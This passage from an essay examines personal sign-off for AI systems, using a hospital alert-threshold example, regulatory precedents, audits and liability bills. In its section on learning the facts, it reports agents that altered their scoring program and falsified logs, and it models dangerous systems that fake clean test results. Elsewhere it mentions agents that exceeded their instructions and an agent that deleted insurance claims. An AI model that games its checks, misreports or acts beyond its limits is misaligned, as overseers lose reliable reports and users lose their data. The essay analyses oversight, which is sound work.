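| 80 | 12 | 55 | 1 | 55 |
| 90 | 7 | 45 | 0 | 45 |

If the officer answers for missed patients, and the hospital counts a patient as missed only when the tool raised no alert, she will choose 30. Her record will show just 7 misses a month. Nurses will reach only 19 of the 100 patients. Another 74 will have an unanswered alert on file, and an inquiry will ask the nurses about those. Her choice will have moved the blame from herself to the nurses, who become the moral crumple zone.

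An officer who is accountable for ignored alerts will prefer a threshold of 80, or 90 if she could lose her job over a single ignored alert. Each one leaves a record that the tool was right and the staff did nothing. At 80, the tool never flags 45 of the deteriorating patients, but the log shows only about one ignored alert a month.

If the overseer answers for staff workload, she will choose a threshold of 90, or perhaps argue against using the tool at all. This need not be selfish. If each review takes 15 minutes, lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 takes about 47 more hours of nursing a month and reaches four more deteriorating patients. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the nurses would otherwise do with the time.

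Of these levels, 70 is the best for reaching patients. To choose it, the officer would have to answer for every deteriorating patient whom no nurse reached, whether the tool or the staff had missed them. She would also have to accept about 53 ignored alerts a month, any of which could lead to a lawsuit.

Leaving the level at 50 may be the most comfortable choice, because she can say she followed the developer's instructions. Yet at this hospital, the default reaches fewer patients than any of the higher levels. The developer may have had a good reason for choosing it, since a level of 50 would reach about 75 patients and be the best in the table if nurses could review 40 alerts a day. But an officer who controls the alert level and not the staffing can't increase the number of alerts nurses review.

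### What the developer must disclose

The officer could not choose between these levels without something like the table, because a single accuracy figure would not help. Suppose the hospital scores 10,000 patient-days a month. At a level of 70, the tool raises 600 alerts, of which 65 are correct and 535 are false, and it misses 35 deteriorating patients. It is right on about 94% of patient-days, while a tool that never raised an alert would be right on about 99%.

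When the rules for high-risk systems take effect, developers will have to give deployers more than this. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, how the developer measured it, what could reduce it, and any foreseeable risks to health or rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well the system works for particular groups of people. The article does not explicitly require results for every alert level, so a developer might comply by reporting results only for the default.

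The officer also needs to know which patients the developer tested the tool on and how many nurses the test hospitals had, or her signature won't mean that she chose the level. The developer's figures, even if honest, may not apply to her own wards. If only 50 patients deteriorated there each month instead of 100, and the tool worked just as well, the share of correct alerts at level 70 would fall from 11% to about 6%. Nurses might then trust the alerts less. The hospital could check whether the figures apply by running the tool for a month without showing anyone the alerts, then comparing its scores with what happened to the patients.

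Updates can also make a signature out of date. If the developer retrains the model and scores rise by 10 points on average, a level of 70 will behave roughly as 60 did before. The number on the officer's form would be the same, but it would no longer set the limit she approved. Article 13 requires developers to disclose changes they planned when they first assessed the system, but an officer would need notice of every change that could affect the scores.

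Error rates would also help the people who use the tool. In the example, 89% of alerts at level 70 are false, so a nurse who dismisses one is usually right. A court that heard only about the one alert she wrongly dismissed might find this hard to believe, and the mock-jury studies suggest the figure could change the court's decision.

If the developer won't provide this information, the officer can honestly vouch only for how the hospital bought and monitors the tool. Her form should say so, because a reader would otherwise assume she had judged the alert level herself.

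### How contracts move the cost

A developer can disclose a lot and still leave the buyer to pay for most of the harm. Suppose the hospital pays £100,000 a year for the tool, and the contract limits the developer's liability to one year's fees. If the tool misses a patient who then suffers brain damage, and the hospital has to pay £5 million, it can recover at most 2% of that from the developer. The developer would have little financial reason to find out whether its default suits a hospital with fewer nurses.

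Instructions can also shift responsibility. A statement that the tool only supports clinical judgment is reasonable, but it can make the clinician responsible for missing almost any error the tool makes. Courts may accept this division of responsibility. In 2020, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* noted that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for medical AI.

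An organisation that uses AI can't easily pass responsibility to the machine. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that deployers of AI agents can't use the agents' unpredictability as a defence. So many agents have publicly exceeded their instructions that a deployer should expect this kind of harm, even if it could not have predicted the particular incident. By that reasoning, Okafor's insurer would have difficulty arguing that the deletion of the claims was unforeseeable.

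Developers may still end up sharing more of the liability. Also in 2024, an American court let a job applicant pursue a claim that Workday, a hiring software company, had acted as an agent of the employers who used its screening tool. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable.

The person who signs off on an AI tool often has no part in negotiating the contract. At the hospital, lawyers and purchasing staff might agree to the £100,000 cap months before the clinical safety officer sees the tool. If she reviewed it before the hospital signed the contract, she could ask for error rates at each alert level, notice of updates, and a higher cap if the developer's figures turned out to be wrong. After the purchase, she may be able to do little more than accept the tool or refuse to sign off on it.

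## Conditions under which sign-off produces care, and the alternatives

People who approve models at AI developers can have as little influence as a hospital's safety officer who first sees a tool after the purchase. The argument that naming a signer makes AI safer depends on five premises:

1. Putting one person's name on a decision makes that person pay closer attention to it.
2. The signer can learn the facts.
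3. The signer can refuse.
4. If the decision is bad, the consequences reach the signer.
5. What the signer fears matches what society has reason to fear.

### Where the argument breaks at an AI developer

There is some evidence that people pay closer attention when they have to sign. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which financial audits improved when lead auditors had to sign their findings. But *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a release may be the last of hundreds of decisions. By then, other people have chosen which training environments to filter, which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. The person signing may study the final report closely and never look at those choices. Rosenbacke and colleagues would put a name on the important ones too. This could help, unless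 the company collects so many signatures that nobody takes them seriously.

Learning the facts is harder still because some of the evidence comes from AI systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that while OpenAI was evaluating agents between May and July 2026, the agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Developers also increasingly use AI to build AI, so a signer may depend on one model to run or grade another model's tests.

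Suppose 10% of systems are dangerous, and honest tests detect 95% of those and never flag a safe one. After a clean report, the chance that a system is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) = 0.6%.

This is below the 1.1% at which extra safeguards become worthwhile if a miss is 90 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of the dangerous systems that the tests would otherwise catch can fake a clean result, the chance that a system is dangerous after a clean report rises to 5.5%, five times that threshold. The signer receives the same report in both cases, so reading it more carefully would not help.

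Refusing also gets harder as the company commits more money. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, who is one of its two signers, also has to find the money for them. Any officer who owns shares in a developer stands to gain from a release, and one who refuses may be replaced by someone more willing.

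The signer may never face the consequences of a bad approval. Anthropic's policy sets no personal penalty, and the American state laws fine the company. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that nobody could sue over human extinction, and that a catastrophe might leave no working legal system. Anything that makes a signer careful about such harms has to happen before they occur.

A signer who faces consequences may still fear the wrong ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, and that with too little exposure "the name is decoration".

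The effect of a heavier penalty depends on which premise fails. A signer who can't learn the facts can't judge better under a heavier penalty, so she will probably move the limit instead. One who can't refuse may put her effort into the paperwork. If she never faces the consequences, a heavier formal penalty changes nothing, and if she fears the wrong outcome, it makes her choice worse. A company should therefore give its signer information and the power to refuse before it increases the penalty she faces.

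### Who writes the limit and who reviews the reasoning

Aviation separates setting a limit from applying it. The US Federal Aviation Administration writes the standards for airliners and lets some Boeing employees judge on its behalf whether an aircraft meets them. An employee under pressure to approve a faulty aircraft can't rewrite the standard to make it pass. Engineers have similar protection because committees write the building codes, but Anthropic's two signers don't.

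Separation works less well when the limit is open to interpretation. The people who set it may also know too little about its effects. A committee that never has to explain a cancelled release can easily set a limit that is too strict.

A company can also judge the signer's recorded reasoning instead of only the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record, before a decision takes effect, who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. If something went badly wrong, reviewers would ask whether the signer had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing. A reasonable decision that turned out badly would pass this review. British regulators apply a similar test when they ask whether a senior banker took reasonable steps. Three of the paper's four writers work on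 tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

Experiments suggest that judging a signer's method helps less on complex tasks, and a signer can always write down her reasons after making up her mind. A careless signer may also go years without an accident that would prompt a review, so random reviews would help. If she approves four systems a year and each approval has a one-in-four chance of being reviewed, she has a 68% chance of at least one review within a year and a 90% chance within two.

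### Counting unnecessary stops

Nuclear regulators have experience of counting false alarms. A scram is a rapid shutdown of a reactor, which an operator or an automatic system can start. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calculates a rate for each plant:

rate = (unplanned scrams / hours of operation) × 7,000.

A plant with two scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) in 8,000 hours has a rate of 1.75 per 7,000 hours. A high rate counts against the plant, so its managers have a reason to fix the faults that lead to scrams. But an operator might hesitate to shut down a reactor in trouble because doing so would raise the rate.

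In 2000, industry representatives raised the concern that counting manual scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) could make operators hesitate to perform them, and they proposed a replacement measure. The NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) reports that both measures counted the same eight scrams in a six-month trial at 13 plants. But the new measure would probably have missed 13 of the 92 scrams that the industry reported in 2000, and it would not have removed the reason to hesitate, so the NRC kept the old one. The old measure still counted manual scrams in April 2026 (Riti, *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, 2026). The summary gives no evidence that operators had hesitated, and a trial with eight scrams could hardly have settled whether they did.

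The NRC's measure counts necessary shutdowns along with unnecessary ones. An AI company that counted every pause against its safety officer would discourage justified pauses too. Counting only the pauses that proved unnecessary would still be unfair, because even the best limit can produce mostly false alarms. In the earlier example of choosing a cut-off, the best limit for society stopped about 504 safe systems and 98 dangerous ones, so about five out of six stops were false alarms.

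A fairer score would deduct 90 points from the officer for a miss and one point for a false alarm. The company would have to keep testing systems after stopping them to find out which had been safe. Somebody would also have to justify weighting a miss 90 times as heavily as a false alarm.

### The power to refuse

American law protects the Boeing employees who act for the FAA. Under the U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020), a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer can be fined personally for interfering with their work. Interference includes harassing them, threatening them, or giving them other duties that conflict with the safety work. By that standard, an AI company should not make its safety officer responsible for launching products.

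The pressure on these employees has continued. In 2020, the FAA accused Boeing managers of threatening to replace workers, and of refusing to interview a manager for promotion because the manager had reported undue pressure, according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure* (2020). The FAA (2025) later found that a Boeing employee had pressed one of these signers to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could meet its delivery schedule, even though the signer had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for this and hundreds of other violations, but its announcement mentioned no penalty for the employee who applied the pressure.

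Toyota lets any assembly-line worker pull a cord to stop production, and nobody may punish them for it. This is harder to copy at an AI developer, where a stop can delay work by months instead of minutes. Managers can make it clear that they want a release to go ahead without threatening anyone, and a law against harassment won't prevent that. A fixed term that only the board can end early would protect a safety officer better, though the board also answers to investors who gain from releases.

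### Pay, indemnity and insurance

An employer can give employees more reason to be careful by withholding pay after an accident. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, give an example in which even losing all of it is not enough. An accident would cause $500,000 of harm, and careful work cuts its probability from 4% to 1%. The care costs the employee $2,000 in effort and prevents $15,000 of expected harm, so it is worthwhile. But an employee who stands to lose only about $32,300 in pay will skip it, because care reduces their expected loss by just 3% of that, or $970.

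To make care worthwhile, the employee must stand to lose at least

$2,000 / (0.04 − 0.01) = $66,667,

which is a little over two years' pay. Deferring pay for several years, or being able to claw it back, could put that much at risk. Barclays' chief executive, for example, had to give back £500,000 of his bonus after the whistleblower case. If investigators would identify the responsible employee only half of the time, the amount at risk would have to double.

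Deferred pay is a weaker safeguard at an AI developer if it is paid in shares, because a fast release can raise their value. The board would also have to decide whether to take the pay back, and its members may have supported the release.

Indemnity and insurance can undo these incentives. If Okafor's employer promises to pay any fine she receives, the threat of a fine will hardly affect her. British financial regulators therefore forbid firms to pay the fines they impose on staff. Polinsky and Shavell would allow both indemnity and insurance as long as the employee and the company together are liable for the whole harm, because the two would then have reason to weigh the loss of care against the benefit of reducing their financial risk. An AI catastrophe could cost far more than any company can pay, so this condition might not hold.

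Banning all liability cover would hurt careful signers too, since they also need lawyers if they are sued. A company could instead pay for a signer's defence but leave her to pay the penalty if a court finds her at fault.

### Dissent and honest mistakes

The NRC's commissioners publish their doubts. In one vote (NRC, 2000), a commissioner noted that some of the agency's own inspectors were unsure whether a new oversight programme would detect falling safety promptly. The commissioner was also concerned about the industry's warning on scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns). A signer who knows that outsiders will read an objection has a reason to answer it properly, and nobody can later deny that it was raised.

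A junior engineer at an AI company has less protection than a commissioner. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give objectors' names only to an independent supervisor, while the public would learn who made the decision and whether anyone had challenged it. They also suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. People could still misuse the system by objecting to everything, since an objection on file protects them if something goes wrong and does them little harm if nothing does.

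European aviation uses the term "just culture" for rules that excuse honest mistakes but not recklessness. Under Regulation 376/2014, organisations should not punish people for decisions that fit their training and experience. This protection does not cover wilful misconduct, or a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, according to the text quoted in *European Union Regulations*, a page for aviation staff.

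If Okafor approved the insurer's agent after misreading a chart and then reported her mistake, she would keep her job under just culture. The insurer could then correct the chart before anyone else misread it. If she had ignored the test engineer's written warning that the agent was deleting claims and approved it anyway, just culture would not protect her. The distinction matters for safety because people who expect punishment for every mistake have a reason to hide the small ones.

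Five years after the regulation came into force, the European Commission found in a review that organisations were filing more and better reports but had difficulty applying just culture. One problem is deciding who judges whether behaviour was unacceptable. In the *European Just Culture Declaration*, ATCEUC, a group of air traffic controllers' unions, asks organisations to define in advance how they will make that judgment and who will take part. AI companies would need to include outsiders, because executives who wanted a quick release could otherwise decide that the signer alone had been reckless. Hindsight bias would remain a problem, as it is in malpractice trials.

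### Committees

A committee can draw on more knowledge than one signer, but the limit it sets depends on its voting rule. Before a rocket launch, controllers ask each station in turn, and one "no-go" stops the countdown. Suppose five reviewers work independently, and each detects 60% of dangerous AI systems but objects to 10% of safe ones.

| Objections needed to stop a release | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped |
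|---|---|---|
| One, from a single reviewer working alone | 60% | 10% |
| One of five | 99% | 41% |
| Two of five | 91% | 8% |
| Three of five | 68% | 1% |

If two objections are enough to block approval, the committee does better than a single reviewer on both kinds of error. Requiring a majority to object loosens the limit a great deal, even though the written number stays the same.

These gains depend on the reviewers judging independently. They are less independent if they rely on one another, as in the experiments on shared inspection, or wait to hear the chief executive's opinion. A company could reduce these problems by asking every reviewer for a written vote before any discussion, then naming one person to answer for the final decision. Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that Anthropic has a management-level risk committee that meets regularly, so its two signers may lack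 a committee's help.

### Outside verification

Outside auditors have less to gain from a release, and they can check facts that a signer would otherwise take on trust. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit:

| Level | Rough cost | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring problems, if the company is mostly telling the truth |
| 2 | $1 million or more | Careless work and cherry-picked results |
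| 3 | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major secret training runs |
| 4 | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even by a determined company |

They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They did not consider the upper two levels feasible yet, but estimated in January 2026 that one might become possible in early 2027 and the other in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. An audit at the second level could confirm that a company had followed its release procedure, but might miss a long-running effort to hide something.

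Auditors' incentives are also imperfect, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to a more lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want an alternative. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying evaluators from a fund to which all participating developers contribute, and letting evaluators halt certain training runs and releases, since a report may arrive too late. But a body with the power to stop something may not use it. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed in 2023.

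An auditor who earns a small fee but could face a ruinous lawsuit may decline to examine the riskiest systems, much as some surgeons avoid the sickest patients. Brundage and colleagues suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow best practice. They also want one lead auditor to be responsible for the whole audit, because responsibility can become unclear when an audit needs several specialist firms. Outside verification therefore mostly moves personal sign-off to someone with fewer reasons to approve, rather than replacing it.

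### Making the company pay

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make a developer liable for any catastrophe its model caused, however careful the developer had been. The bill covers harms such as 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims would struggle to prove negligence because the evidence is inside the company.

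If the company has to pay for all the harm, personal liability may seem unnecessary. The company knows its staff better than a court does, and it would have both the means and the incentive to reward careful work and dismiss careless people. Its prices would also reflect the risks it creates. Fining employees as well would mostly lead them to demand higher pay. Polinsky and Shavell agree that company liability is enough when the company can impose large enough penalties on its own staff.

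The reply is that people give little weight to losses that fall on shareholders. For an employee without shares, the worst penalty may be dismissal, and a skilled AI researcher can find another job. An executive with 1% of the shares bears 1% of the company's losses and receives 1% of its gains, which gives her a fairly balanced view of misses and false alarms as long as the company can pay for the harm. If a catastrophe costs ten times what the company is worth, a miss that is 90 times as bad as a false alarm for society is only 9 times as bad for shareholders. As in the earlier cut-off example, a signer with that ratio would set a much looser limit.

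Polinsky and Shavell therefore recommend strict liability for the company and penalties for negligent individuals, since a limited penalty gives people a stronger incentive to take care under a negligence rule, as in Shavell's example of the $2,000 precaution. They warn that if courts make mistakes, employees may become too cautious or avoid worthwhile activities. In their model, larger fines on the company would not make employees more careful, because the company would already be doing all it could to achieve that. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties can even discourage professional firms from monitoring their own staff for misconduct.

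The model bill may not keep the company's liability separate from the individual's. It defines a developer to include any "person" who controls a developer through day-to-day managerial authority over training, evaluation or release. A court could read this to include an executive who approves releases. That executive would then owe damages for a catastrophe even after taking every reasonable precaution. Board members without such authority are exempt, which gives them a reason to stay out of safety decisions.

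The bill would also cancel contracts that require anyone other than a developer to cover a developer's liability. This would protect small businesses that buy AI models, but the wording might also affect insurance policies. The bill would apparently let a company indemnify an executive, because the company is itself a developer.

Others want to reduce liability. Developers can already be liable for negligence under ordinary American law, as Lawfare explains. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would protect a developer that published its safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, so it would excuse ordinary carelessness. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers'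 misuse if they accept certification by private bodies under government oversight. Brundage and colleagues warn against giving companies broad protection in return for shallow audits, because this would weaken the incentive to take care without adding much knowledge.

Another article in Lawfare proposes that frontier developers share the remaining liability for harms that would bankrupt one company. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, but careful companies would pay for the failures of careless ones.

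### Scapegoats and people who decline the job

Naming one person makes it easier for everyone else to blame her. The law can add to this pressure. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* explains that prosecuting a company generally requires a person with a guilty mind, which an AI system can't have. Rosenbacke and colleagues want any review to examine the institution as well as the signer, and accept that a complex failure may not trace back to one person.

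An approval could also list what the signer did not control. Okafor might write that she had not chosen the test tasks and could not switch off the agent, so an inquiry would know to question the test engineer and the chief technology officer too. She could abuse this by disclaiming everything, like the engineer who stamped the church plans. If the list is long, the insurer should not accept the approval until her job is changed or another signer is found.

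Some capable people may refuse a job that requires personal sign-off. *Held to account* (Blackett-Ord, 2018) describes a survey of financial managers and compliance officers in Britain, the United States, Singapore and Hong Kong. Half thought the level of regulatory scrutiny was about right, and just over a quarter thought it was too high. Blackett-Ord, who ran a compliance consultancy, predicted that some future managers would turn down senior roles. British banks have still filled most of their senior roles, but probably far fewer people understand both advanced AI and catastrophic risk than could fill those roles.

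Heavy liability could also attract the wrong people. Suppose a company's limit misses 16% of dangerous systems, and its safety officer will be personally liable for every miss. A candidate who thinks 10% of systems are dangerous expects 16 misses per 1,000 systems. One who thinks only 1% are dangerous expects 1.6, so will accept less extra pay for the risk. The company might then hire the candidate who is less likely to ask for a stricter limit. Penalising only negligence would reduce this problem, because the more worried candidate could protect herself by doing the job carefully.
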